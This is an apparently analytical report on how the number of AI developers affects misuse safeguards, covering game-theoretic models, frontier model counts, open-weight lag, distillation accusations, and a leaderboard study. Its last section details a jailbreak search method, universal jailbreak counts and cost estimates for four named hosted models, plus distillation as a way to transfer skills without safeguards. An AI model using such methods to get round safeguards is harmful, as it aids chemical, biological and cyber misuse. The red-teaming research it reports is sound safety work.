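Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two firms may hold back without any agreement. In their model, danger arises when the leading firm's capabilities pass a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race forever, and when it is high enough, they can't race forever in any equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities until deployment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities.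 The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. Language model developers release new models several times a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. But it assumes that any disaster hurts both firms, which again fits misuse badly.

### The decision to release

A developer that is neither greedy nor in a hurry can still release a harmful model because it has misjudged the consequences. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that as more people are able to act, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will make this kind of mistake, even if they all want only what is best for everyone.

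Suppose that several developers could each publish the weights of a similar model, and that publication has a true value $V$ to the world. Each developer estimates $V$ with an independent random error and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1), so the estimates are right on average. If $V=-1$, a developer publishes only when its error is greater than 1, which has a 16 per cent chance. However, the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone publishes. By the at-least-one formula, the chance that at least one developer publishes is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

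The chance that at least one of ten developers publishes falls as the release becomes more harmful, from 21 per cent at $V=-2$ to about 1 per cent at $V=-3$. The problem is therefore worst for releases that do moderate net harm, about which sensible people can disagree. Having more developers helps when a release would do net good. At $V=1$, a single developer wrongly holds back 16 per cent of the time, but ten will almost never all do so.

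Bostrom and colleagues give a parallel from the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

As a remedy, they propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. This can fail because the evidence is itself dangerous to share, or because people still disagree after seeing it.

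A developer can also correct for its own optimism without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if every other developer has decided against publishing, so it should treat their reluctance as evidence that its own estimate may be too high. If the values of possible releases also follow a standard normal distribution, so that good and bad releases are equally likely, each of two developers should publish only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1. For a release worth $-1$, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four developers publishes from about 50 per cent to 9. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that few people can do this calculation for a real decision.

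The other option is to let the group decide, through laws, customs or a vote. If five developers vote on a release worth $-1$ and all obey the majority, the chance of publication drops from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. Letting one arbitrarily chosen developer decide for everyone would lower it to 16 per cent. Biologists made a similar collective decision in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until a conference the next year agreed on guidelines. Developers in several countries would find this harder. If each defers to national law, the same problem arises between countries, because the most permissive country then decides. A vote also helps little if one participant intends to publish whatever the result.

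The most serious objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues this partly from the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some excess of it was useful. It's hard to see a comparable pressure against releasing language models, since the companies are competing for users.

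The model omits that commercial motive, so it may underestimate how often developers release. It also assumes that developers make errors independently, which tends to overestimate the chance that at least one releases, because developers who rely on the same safety tests will tend to make the same mistakes. Finally, the model has each developer decide once about the same release, but the first publication can change later decisions, for instance through competitor clauses.

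### Why extra care can gain little

Protection against attackers who search for the easiest model to misuse depends on the least protected capable model. Hirshleifer (1983) described such situations in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. He observed that the amount of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they help to provide it, isn't always the sum of the contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contributor provides.

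Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this to the reliability and security of computer systems. Agent $i$ puts in effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit and values a working system at $v_i$. In the weakest-link case, the agent's payoff is

$$v_i\,P(\min(x_1,\dots,x_n))-c_i x_i$$

where $P$ is the chance that the system works. Effort beyond the lowest level in the group costs money and achieves nothing. Each agent therefore matches the least careful of the others, up to the level that it would choose if the outcome depended on it alone. Reliability can be no higher than the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost is willing to pay for. It can also be lower, because if nobody else makes any effort, there is no point in starting.

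Suppose, for example, that $P(x)=1-e^{-x}$ and that every developer values success at 1. A developer whose effort costs $c$ per unit then stops adding effort when the chance of success reaches $1-c$. A careful company with a cost of 0.05 would aim for 95 per cent. If its rival has a cost of 0.5 and stops at 50 per cent, the careful company gains nothing by aiming higher than 50 per cent.

In this model, the number of developers matters only if the developers differ. If their costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the average chance of success is 75 per cent with one developer, 60 per cent with four and 55 per cent with ten, because a larger group is more likely to include one with high costs.

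Hirshleifer concludes that a weakest-link rule makes the usual shortfall in public goods considerably smaller. Varian finds that when contributions add up, everyone relies on the agent with the most to gain relative to its costs. Nobody can do that under a weakest-link rule, because any agent that contributes too little lowers the result for itself as well. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* support the prediction that people leave the work to others least often under this rule.

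But this encouraging result depends on the contributors being the people who benefit, because the best outcome in Varian's model counts only the agents' own gains and losses. If the public bears most of the harm from misuse, developers could reach the best outcome for themselves and still provide far too little protection. Varian's model also omits some reasons for a careful developer to exceed the minimum. The developer may not want an attacker to have used its own language model, and its safeguards still matter for attackers who don't look for another one.

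### Reasons for rivals to be more careful

Competition can reward safeguards if customers avoid unsafe products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this effect in a race between two developers who share a market in proportion to their speed. A developer that ignores safety moves faster, but with some probability the public finds out and the developer earns nothing.

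Suppose that ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and that precautions cost 5 per cent of the market's value. In a single round against a safe rival, a safe developer gets half the market minus that cost, or 45 per cent. An unsafe developer gets 60 per cent if nobody finds out and nothing if somebody does, so ignoring safety is more profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. Public comparisons such as FAR.AI's leaderboard could raise that chance. However, losing the whole market is an extreme penalty, and some users prefer a model that refuses less.

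Business customers may care more about safety than individual users do, because a chatbot's mistakes can embarrass the company that deploys it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one language model provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each firm can pay for extra safety training to reduce such accidents. This lowers the firm's costs and takes business from its rivals, so it has more reason to invest than it would if the firms were maximising their joint profit. In the model, when five firms sell moderately similar services, a firm gains 2.3 times as much from its own safety improvement as the industry gains as a whole, and the difference comes out of its rivals' profits.

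Adding firms doesn't necessarily make each one safer, because each sells less and so gains less from reducing accidents. If market size and the similarity of the firms' products stay the same, that gain falls by more than half as the number of firms rises from two to ten. The provider has more reason to invest when it has more customers, since one improvement serves them all. It may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit.

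Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and has only one main provider, so it can't show how rivalry between frontier developers affects their safeguards. It also concerns harm to the customer's business, and a customer such as a travel agency loses little if a stranger uses the same language model to plan an attack. The agency's demand for safety might still help indirectly, because training a chatbot not to give bad advice can also teach it to refuse requests for help with misconduct.

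Legal liability could make developers pay for harm to strangers. Varian finds that the type of liability matters in the weakest-link case, where the system needs effort from everyone. If one agent must compensate another for every failure, the agent receiving compensation loses nothing and has no reason to make any effort. A negligence rule avoids this problem because the court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls short pays for the damage.

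The victims of misuse don't supply the safeguards, so compensating them would not weaken anyone's effort in this way. Strict liability might therefore work better than Varian's result implies. But under either rule, a court needs to know which model the attacker used, which is hard to establish when the attacker runs an open-weight model in private.

Developers may also copy the leaders. Varian considers agents who act in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. In the weakest-link case, the agents no longer get stuck at a low level of effort that none of them wants, because the leader can count on the others to match its effort. But they match it only up to the level they find worthwhile. The leader could raise that level by making safeguards cheaper for the others, for instance by publishing its methods. Lower costs would have no effect on a developer that sees no benefit in preventing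 misuse.

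## How many developers there are and how far apart they stand

Putting real numbers into these models requires deciding what to count. Most published counts use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is easier to estimate than how dangerous the model is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has listed 33 publicly disclosed models up to mid-2025 that probably used at least $10^{25}$ operations, about half of its estimate for GPT-4. Two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, used more than $10^{26}$. Another 22 models may have used more than $10^{25}$.

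Many of these estimates are rough. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For some models, it could base its estimate only on the company's resources.

### Forecasts of the number of models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will have passed each training compute threshold by the end of 2028. They started with the total computing power devoted to AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year in their median case. That figure averages the 6.3 they found in data on past training and the 3.4 in a separate forecast of chip supply and use, with three times as much weight on the second. They assumed that 40 per cent of the computing power would go into training released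 models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of the total.

| Year | Above $10^{25}$ by year's end | Above $10^{26}$ by year's end | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest |
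|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

*Median forecasts by Kumar and Manning, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.*

The number of models above a fixed size threshold grows quickly, but the number close in size to the largest model stays at about 15 a year because the largest model keeps growing. Fixed thresholds are more relevant to misuse because an attack that takes a certain level of skill doesn't become harder when the leading models improve. More and more developers can therefore build models that reach that level, even if the number of developers at the front stays small.

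Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It estimates the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and run length, then assumes that the sizes of other models relative to that run follow the historical distribution. The 2027 projection falls to about 10 if investment stalls and only one or two developers keep up, and rises to about 80 if AI proves lucrative and many companies join in.

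Epoch AI's forecast of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast of 24 for almost the same date. Both forecasts use the same database of past models, so their agreement supports them less than it would if they used separate data. Kumar and Manning also checked that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to those years.

It is unclear from the newest data whether the forecasts are on track. Epoch AI's table of models up to May 2026 includes one more above $10^{26}$ FLOP, xAI's Grok 4, which brings the number publicly estimated to be above that level to at least three. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven. But the table has no compute estimate for most recent closed models, including everything from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so the count may be lower than forecast only because companies keep their compute figures secret.

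### From models to developers

Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made 19. Three of the 33 models generate video and have little to do with the misuse discussed here. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it would be a single entry. Counting every version on sale would raise the number of models but not the number of companies making decisions about safeguards.

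The forecast of 165 for 2028 counts models, so using it as the number of developers in the at-least-one formula would be a mistake. At the 2025 ratio of almost three models per developer, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. Even 60 is probably too high, because the forecast is cumulative and established companies release more models every year.

Counting by compute also leaves out some of the most relevant companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are not among the 12, because none of their models was on the list in mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro, from April 2026, used just under $10^{25}$ operations, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also open-weight, used a little over half as much.

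Counting developers by model capability avoids this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that GPT-5 gets 150.

| Developer | Country | Model | Released | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 | Hosted |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 | Hosted |
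| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156 | Hosted |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 | Hosted |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | Open-weight |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149 | Hosted |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | Hosted |
| Z.AI | China | GLM-5 | February 2026 | 147 | Open-weight |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146 | Open-weight |

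*Nine developers near the frontier in late May 2026, with a high-scoring model from each. Scores from Epoch AI.*

The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order of the top four could easily be different. The table also omits ByteDance in China and Mistral in France, which were both on the 2025 list. By early December 2026, Amazon had become a tenth developer near the frontier by publishing the weights of its Ergo model. The companies at the top also had newer models by then, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

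Developers can change how they release their models. Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models but offers Muse Spark only as a hosted model, and Alibaba has released models both ways. In its November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. About ten is a reasonable value for $n$, the number of developers at the frontier, and perhaps half of them publish the weights of models close to their best.

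### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Suppose an open-weight model comes out on day $d$ with a score of $s$, and let $F(t)$ be the best score of any closed model released by day $t$. The usual measure of the lag is

$$L = d-\min\{t : F(t)\ge s\}$$

which is the time since a closed model first did at least as well.

| Study | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day, general ability | 4 months on average |
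| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, general ability | 177 days |

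Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day in the period and takes the average. It allows for uncertainty in the scores by counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled estimates. This is generous to open-weight models. If Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average would be six months.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only skills useful for cyberattacks, using 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer simulated attacks. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on the short tasks, but only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the longer attacks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to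 10 months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on an index with a fixed scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same score. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Studies that measure the lag on the day an open-weight model is released will therefore report shorter lags than studies that average over the weeks between releases.

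The choice of tests makes an even bigger difference. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. AISI put it five months behind on the short cyber tasks, while CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind on tests of cyber skills, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that aren't public. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or test questions can end up in its training data, so DeepSeek's two-month figure is probably too short. The lags AISI reports may be slightly too long, though, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models.

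Defenders want to know how long it will take an open-weight model to match a new closed model, and measuring back from the open-weight model can underestimate that time. On Epoch AI's scores, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that level more than eight months later, in April 2026. But Kimi K2.6 scored 152, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded only five months earlier. Open-weight models improve in jumps, so a level that a closed model reaches just after one jump may go unmatched until the next.

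The lag also shows no clear trend. The cyber lag measured by AISI shortened, while the general lag measured by Epoch AI rose slightly from an earlier average of three months. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line of best fit through the lags on one index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Doubleword warned that a single benchmark is an incomplete measure, and on 3 December Raschka measured a lag of three months.

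The lag is shorter between developers of hosted models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and AISI found them about equally good at the short cyber tasks. If either model had lacked adequate safeguards, that level of capability would have been available without them immediately.

### Why dangerous abilities can lag differently

How far a model lags in general ability is a poor guide to how far it lags in any particular dangerous skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind by Raschka's count when its weights came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the leaders at attacking software. The test was to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code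 execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The same assessment tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are also cheap, as AISI estimated that one long attempt costs 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and about 1 dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and one success in ten attempts gives a very uncertain estimate of the true success rate.

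Other tests suggest a shorter lag in cyber capabilities. The security company Irregular uses a set of long attack scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved some within months.

Part of a lag can also be deliberate. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one programming test, but only about half as high as GPT-6 Astra on a test of exploiting software flaws. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. Moonshot says the released model solves 81 per cent of the problems in an internal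 cyber test, while a version without the restriction solves 90.5 per cent. The retraining experiments on filtered biology models suggest that other people could restore some of the missing ability.

The cyber lag may not apply to biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results, and open-weight models had almost caught up with OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology by August 2025. The lag can also be unusually long on one kind of task, such as reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, where Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind.

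An open-weight model can match an earlier closed model and still trail the current leader. When AISI published its cyber study, no open-weight model had been shown to match the large improvements seen in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind a closed model with the same score, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model scored 60.

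These lags are also measured from public release. A developer may have had the capability in private for some time before that, but defenders benefit from the extra time only if the developer gives them early access. Even after a model's weights are published, a lone attacker may have to rent hardware or wait for a smaller model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, far more than an ordinary computer can handle.

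### What helps followers catch up

Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation required by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, and it expects chips to perform about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year. At these rates, a developer that waits a year would pay about 15 to 43 per cent of the original cost. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 took little more than a quarter of the computation used for GPT-4, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

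Meanwhile, competing for first place is getting more expensive. Epoch AI's median projection is that the computers for the largest training run will cost 200 billion dollars by 2030. So the number of developers able to reach last year's level can grow even if few can afford to lead.

Published research spreads the cheaper methods to other developers. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 along with a technical report, software that makes training and running large models more efficient, and tools for operating many AI agents. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot claims that the design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same computation. Other developers can test that claim and copy what works. Companies can also build on published weights, so more people make decisions about safeguards even if the number of developers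 stays the same.

Access to chips limits how many companies can follow. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and announced further restrictions in November 2026. A shortage makes large training runs harder, but it also gives Chinese developers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less computation, such as distillation.

### The dispute over distillation

In ordinary distillation, a developer gives a strong model many questions or tasks and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. The answers can include worked solutions and computer code, which would be expensive to produce from scratch. The weaker model learns selected skills but not everything the stronger model can do, and the developer still needs advanced chips.

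Chinese researchers have openly described some of their work using US models to train Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the practice has spread from universities into industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes one case from the review, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate and process them, and trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 examples.

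The accusations of 2026 concern collecting model outputs on a much larger scale, in secret and against the terms of service. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had found. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that US agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of that month. OpenAI said it had found related activity across more than 15,000 users and traced a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

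The Information, a technology news outlet, then reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data that would confirm this. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

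The evidence that large-scale collection took place is stronger than the evidence that it explains the catch-up. American companies can see suspicious accounts on their own servers, but they can't see what a Chinese company later puts into its training data. The sixteen million exchanges far outnumber the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai study, but we can't tell from that count how much worse the resulting models would have been without them. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese expert who calls distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Sources in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also account for the progress.

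The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusations, since a model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar tests and badly elsewhere. A company that trained its own model with less computing power and focused on popular benchmarks could produce the same pattern, so the results are weak evidence for the accusations.

A better test would be whether followers fall further behind when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic said early evidence on its new defences showed a 90 to 99 per cent drop in the data distillers collected, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation may matter less than its critics think, or the companies may have switched to distilling OpenAI's models, as the unnamed sources claim.

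Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, can pass on skills without safeguards. The new model doesn't acquire the original developer's classifiers and account monitoring, because those run on that developer's servers. It can learn to refuse harmful requests if its training examples include refusals, but its developer chooses which examples to keep and may discard refusals as useless. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, refusals rarely interfered with the tests.

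The original model's safeguards may still limit what distillation can transfer. If Claude refuses to write an attack, that attack can't become a training example. But Kaunismaa and colleagues found that even a well-guarded model's outputs can make another model more capable of harm. Developers who host their models can therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities by detecting bulk collection of outputs as well as by blocking harmful answers.

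## The same misuse tests run on different companies' hosted models

About ten developers have models near the frontier, but we can't infer from that number how likely each one is to have inadequate safeguards. Companies' own reports aren't enough to estimate this, because a company usually compares its new model with its previous one and not with a rival's. Several outside groups now test models from different companies with the same harmful requests. Their results show how much safeguards differed at the time of the test, but are much weaker evidence of whether the number of companies contributed to those differences.

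### FAR.AI's tests of four companies

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, is the most systematic comparison. The researchers tested the flagship hosted models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI between late June and mid-July 2026. They used language models to draft 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these questions. The other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

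An attack in this study is a way of presenting a request so that the model answers it. The team assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 components, most of them based on publicly known techniques. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together another 500 by hand.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks first. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining attacks on another 24 requests and again kept those that worked on at least half. Finally, they ran the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

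| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 58 dollars |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 278 dollars |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over 14,200 dollars |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over 14,200 dollars |

*Results from Timm and colleagues. Each jailbreak counted here works in at least one of the five domains.*

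More than three quarters of the hand-built attacks were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. Grok and Gemini tended to be weakest in the same domains against both hand-built and random attacks, so the results don't just reflect one red-teamer's habits.

The four models behaved almost the same when no attack was used. Timm and colleagues sent each request to each model ten times. No model complied with any of the 180 requests that stated a harmful purpose. Of the 180 technical requests, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. A test without attacks would have missed most of the difference between the companies.

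The team used an automated judge to classify attacks as successes or failures. On 600 human-labelled responses, it counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros for the other two companies, because people who read 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

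The judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct, so some of the jailbreaks might produce confident-sounding instructions that don't work. Timm and colleagues doubt that this would change the comparison, because the differences are so large.

### What the dollar figures measure

The 58 dollars for Grok is FAR.AI's spending on queries in the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With 63 jailbreaks, that implies total spending of about 3,700 dollars. The total for Gemini is about 5,000 dollars. These figures exclude the cost of building the toolkit, and they hold only if the company doesn't notice the search and close the account.

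An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also estimated the cost for someone who tries attacks one at a time. This attacker tests each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. The cost is roughly

$$\text{price per query}\times\text{attacks tried}\times\text{queries per attack}$$

with a correction for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten different tricks. Leaving out biology, this gives between 102 and 206 dollars for Grok, depending on the domain, and between 307 and 581 for Gemini.

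The two methods can produce very different cost estimates. For cyberattacks with Grok, the average cost in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is 24 dollars, while the one-at-a-time estimate is 206 dollars. The ranking is much more stable than the prices. Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every set of assumptions that FAR.AI tried. An attacker with the toolkit and 500 dollars could afford to break Grok in four of the five domains by either estimate.

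The figure for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound, and it comes from the failures. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all the possible random attacks are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random attacks all miss is

$$(1-q)^{1000}\approx e^{-1000q}$$

This probability drops to 5 per cent when $q$ is about $3/1000$, which statisticians call the rule of three. If more than 0.3 per cent of the attacks worked, the search would very probably have found one. Someone searching in the same way should therefore expect to try at least about 330 attacks. FAR.AI converts a bound of this kind into a cost of at least 14,200 dollars.

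Many jailbreaks could still exist. The components can be combined in more than a hundred million ways, and 0.3 per cent of those would be over 300,000 jailbreaks. If only one attack in a thousand worked, there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 tries. The bound also covers only this kind of search. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which cost more but can work better against well-defended models. FAR.AI also reports the same figure, 14,200 dollars, for every model and domain where it found no jailbreaks, so the figure can't show whether Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected.

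### Strong in biology, weak elsewhere

Grok's weakness doesn't extend to biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The hand-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many or more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3.

A developer's new model can therefore be safer in one domain and no safer, or even worse, in the others. xAI evidently could strengthen a safeguard within one generation, so the remaining gaps seem to reflect its priorities more than its ability. The earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks in any domain either, so successive releases from one company tend to resemble each other.

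The zeros in biology are less reassuring than those in other domains, because the automated judge missed a third of the real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold. The ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that an attack could still pass. The comparison between the two Grok models is also fair, since the same judge scored both.

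Results may be better in biology partly because all four companies screen for it. FAR.AI recorded how often a company's servers blocked an undisguised request before the model could respond.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
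| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of undisguised harmful requests blocked before the model responded, averaged over the two sets of requests used by Timm and colleagues.*

Blocking of this kind explains only part of the results. OpenAI's servers stopped almost none of the chemical requests, yet no attack broke GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, presumably because the model kept refusing or OpenAI had other checks. xAI's servers stopped 39 per cent of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still among the domains where Grok was easy to break.

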